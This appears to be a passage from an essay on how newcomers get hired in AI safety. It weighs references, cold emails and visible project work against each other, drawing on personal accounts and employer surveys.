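Nanda considers most references useless unless they come from someone the manager knows and trusts, or from a culture the manager understands. He thinks people who write references, especially in the US, exaggerate so much that it amounts to lying. The exaggeration varies from place to place, so a manager who doesn't know the referee can't tell how much to discount the praise.

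After three months of working with a newcomer, a researcher can say whether the newcomer finishes experiments and catches their own mistakes, but after one call they can only report that the newcomer asked good questions. Junior researchers have more time for newcomers, but their recommendation may mean little to a hiring manager. People who recently did good work in MATS may be a sensible compromise, because their own mentors often know the people who hire.

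An advocate inside a team can't replace the interviews. Bricken had to go through all the standard ones, and he says some people seem great until it turns out they can't code. Nanda's team has often turned down promising researchers because their engineering was too weak.

### People who got in

In January 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a thread of success stories about people who had got into AI research. One was about Keller Jordan, who had no publications when he brought Behnam Neyshabur an idea for improving one of Neyshabur's papers. That contact got Jordan started in research, with a mentor and a paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. But his job at OpenAI seems to have come from later public work. OpenAI noticed him for his carefully documented work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible.

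Brown also told the story of Sholto Douglas, who gave more detail on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Douglas had failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and was working as a management consultant. He did his own research from 10pm to 2am almost every night and for at least six hours a day at weekends. James Bradbury, then at Google, saw him asking questions online about how to train large models on Google's chips. Bradbury thought he knew everyone asking such questions, so he looked at Douglas's blog and got in touch. Google hired Douglas partly as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic outsider with some of its best engineers.

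Neither of these is an AI safety case, and in the second one the established researcher wrote to the newcomer. Chris Olah's story is closer. Jeff Dean of Google told Douglas that one of his most important hires came from a cold email sent by Olah, who had no formal background in machine learning. Olah later led OpenAI's interpretability team and helped to start Anthropic. The story is second-hand, though, and dates from when Google's AI research group was new and presumably got much less mail.

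In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said that several of his own cold emails were very important to him and that he spent a week writing each one. He also said that 99% of the cold emails he got were terrible, so a good one could easily be the best of the week. At the time, people couldn't yet generate a decent email in seconds.

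### Longer and less tidy attempts

*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is by Jim, an urban planning consultant who decided at 57 to start working on existential risks. By the end of 2024 he had logged about 740 hours on the move, including about 67 hours on 136 one-to-one conversations. Some of these were probably warm introductions, since they came through coaches, courses, conferences and recommendations. He spent about 81 hours on 21 job applications, nearly four hours each.

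At EA Global in London he talked to the founders of Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. He joined its programme that November and met two people from Cadenza Labs, a research group. For six months he was the group's unpaid, part-time chief operating officer. When he applied to become operations director at MATS, he had two references from the Catalyze programme and one from contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He got the job in June 2025, after 50 rejections.

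Jim had not improved his core skills much in that time, but he had learned how the field worked, and people in it could now vouch for him. His route depended on a supportive family, enough money to work part-time, and no deadline, so it isn't open to someone who needs a salary soon.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes contacting two AI safety organisations and volunteering for both. She redesigned the events page of AISafety.com and the other organisation's whole website. After six months she had some promising leads but no paid contract. She had also heard rumours of organisations exploiting people who felt they had to work for free to get into the field.

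Another volunteer, Bryce Robertson, had a better outcome. According to *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, he had been helping out competently at the organisation behind AISafety.com's resources, and the person running it handed it over to him. People probably accept an offer of free work more often than a request for advice, but newcomers should agree at the start how long the work will last and whether they can expect a reference.

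### Skill or connections?

Marius Hobbhahn applied to several AI safety organisations in 2022 and reached the final stages more than once, but never got an offer. He then started one, Apollo Research, and ran 70 to 100 interviews there in 2023. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he concludes that connections help a little but cannot replace skill. He advises people to get good at the work they want to do and make the results easy to see.

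Hobbhahn compares two candidates for an interpretability job who have similar degrees and equally interesting ideas. One has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Three months is little compared with five years of education, but the employer can see how well that candidate works, whether they finish things, and that they still want to do interpretability afterwards. In Hobbhahn's own case, several people and organisations invited him to apply for a job or help with a project, and nearly all of them mentioned one of his blog posts.

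Hobbhahn believes hiring is fair, partly because he often knew the person who got the job instead of him and agreed that they were a better fit. But he was comparing himself only with the people who were hired, and employers never find out how well the people they rejected early would have done. Nanda made a similar point in a comment on the post. He finds CV screening very noisy, and after giving MATS applicants a ten-hour task, he accepts a lot of people who look mediocre on paper. In response, Hobbhahn changed his description of what a rejection without an interview means from "You clearly aren't there yet" to "You might not be there yet".

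If CVs are such a poor guide, a conversation might help most at this first stage. Estimates of how long AI safety organisations spend on each application range from 30 seconds to about five minutes. A half-hour call gives a newcomer 6 to 60 times as much attention. But it only helps with a job if the researcher has some say in hiring or is willing to speak to someone who does.

Competition has made early screening harder to pass. Hobbhahn guessed in 2023 that most tech companies working on AI safety got more than 100 applications per position. In 2026 one organisation got 670 for one special projects job. The jobs are too different for these figures to show a trend, and many of the 670 applicants may have been unsuitable. But another hiring manager routinely finds at least 20 people per round who look ready for the next stage, so even a well-qualified applicant should expect to be rejected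 most of the time. The fellowships are not an easy alternative, since Anthropic, for example, appears to reject nearly everyone who applies to its fellowship.

Hiring through connections also has a drawback for the field. Ben West, who hires generalists, commented on Marais's post that asking trusted people for referrals works well but means never hiring from outside one's own circle. Cold outreach is one of the few ways an outsider can get into such a circle.

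### What employers say they look for

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the dominant hiring signal was direct experience of working with the candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had that experience. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. An organisation with nobody free to train a new employee needs someone who can work almost unsupervised, and a hiring mistake takes up time it can't spare. General academic references counted for little because, in the words of one comment, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

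MATS stands to benefit from this result, since its fellowship is a way to get such a reference. But its interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only works well under close supervision. If so, a couple of pleasant calls give a researcher very little basis for a reference.

This seems to contradict Hobbhahn, who gives connections a minor role. The two views conflict less if a reference is mostly a report on someone's skill from a person who has seen it. Meeting lots of people at conferences doesn't lead to that kind of reference, but working with one of them might.

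BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers most want people who can lead their own work from the start. A few impressive projects can be enough to show this, and candidates who care about the problem don't need years in AI safety. BlueDot also uses the article to promote its own free course.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (September 2025) reports advice to job hunters from 38 people running prominent organisations. They strongly emphasised publishing one's work, and also suggested going to events and getting to know people. West is sceptical of the usual advice to write in public, at least for generalists, and would rather people succeed at the work they want to be hired for. For Marais, that would be a good website.

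None of these three studies counted how successful candidates first came into contact with their employers. An organisation could find out fairly easily by asking its last 20 recruits, and the answers would be more useful to newcomers than another list of desirable qualities.

### Policy jobs

Personal contacts matter more in policy than in machine learning engineering, because a policy adviser who knows nobody in Congress will struggle to do the job. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours thought getting to know people was especially important in Washington, DC. BlueDot describes the ideal policy lead as someone with a strong network who can get a document in front of the right people.

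A good network doesn't replace experience. The people MATS Research interviewed wanted candidates who had worked in government, because much of what candidates need to know about political timing and how agencies behave isn't written down. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding is less certain. 80,000 Hours' respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty.

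*Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* is by a former scientist who left Microsoft and moved into AI and biosecurity policy. They had read a lot about AI but made real progress only once they started talking to people. They now advise newcomers to message more people on LinkedIn, especially those with a similar background. At EA Global, people talked them out of building a directory of AI safety resources because others had already made one. After asking many people to review their CV and give them practice interviews, they got a three-month fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The fellowship was temporary, but a fellowship is a good place to get a reference.

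### Why success stories can't show how often outreach works

The share of cold writers who get a job is a simple fraction:

success rate = people who got a job after writing cold / everyone who wrote cold

Success stories reveal a little about how many people got jobs through cold outreach, but nothing about how many tried it. Suppose 20 of the people AI safety organisations hire in a year started by writing to a stranger. If 400 newcomers wrote such messages, 5% of them got jobs, but if 10,000 did, only 0.2% got jobs. Readers would see the same 20 stories in either case, because people whose emails led nowhere rarely write about it.

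In interviews published in 2026, 18 experienced professionals described trying to enter AI safety, and seven of them had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. The interviewers found most of the 18 through an earlier article about hiring problems, so the group may over-represent people who were having trouble.

Even a reliable success rate wouldn't show that the messages caused the success. Jordan had an idea that could improve a published paper, and someone that capable might have found another way in. Bricken thinks he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, though at least a year later, so the chance meeting may only have helped him get there sooner. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to ask a randomly chosen half of a large group of applicants to write to a researcher first, then compare how many in each half got hired.

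Luck clearly plays a part, since Hume could easily have been standing somewhere else. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people should maximise their "luck surface area" by knowing people and sometimes saying yes to things, and he says he ended up running his own team by accident. This is reasonable advice, but people can't use it to decide whether to spend their time writing emails or running experiments.

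### Dividing the time

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes how Daniel Ziegler prepared to apply to OpenAI after leaving his doctorate. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 important ones on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He then reproduced a handful, sometimes working 12 hours a day. After six weeks, in which he could have written six emails at Olah's pace, he got a job on OpenAI's safety team.

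Ziegler's story is also a success story, and an old one. But his weeks of work would have left him with useful skills even if OpenAI had said no, while six unanswered emails leave the sender with much less. Olah's emails also involved more than writing, since much of the week presumably went into understanding the recipient's research.

It therefore makes sense for most people aiming at technical jobs to spend most of their time on research and applications, and a few hours on messages whenever they have something to show. They can use the same project in an email and an application, and if it is public, someone may find it without being contacted. Ines, the invented physics student, spent three weeks on her replication and could write to Daniel about it in an afternoon.

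Writing earlier can be worthwhile if the answer might change what the newcomer works on. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a newcomer describes choosing between two possible mentors, Owain and Beth, without contacting either. They chose Owain, partly because they doubted that AI companies would act on evidence that a model was dangerous. They did not know that Beth's group was already evaluating GPT-4, though two short messages might have been enough to find out. They think knowing this could have changed their decision considerably.
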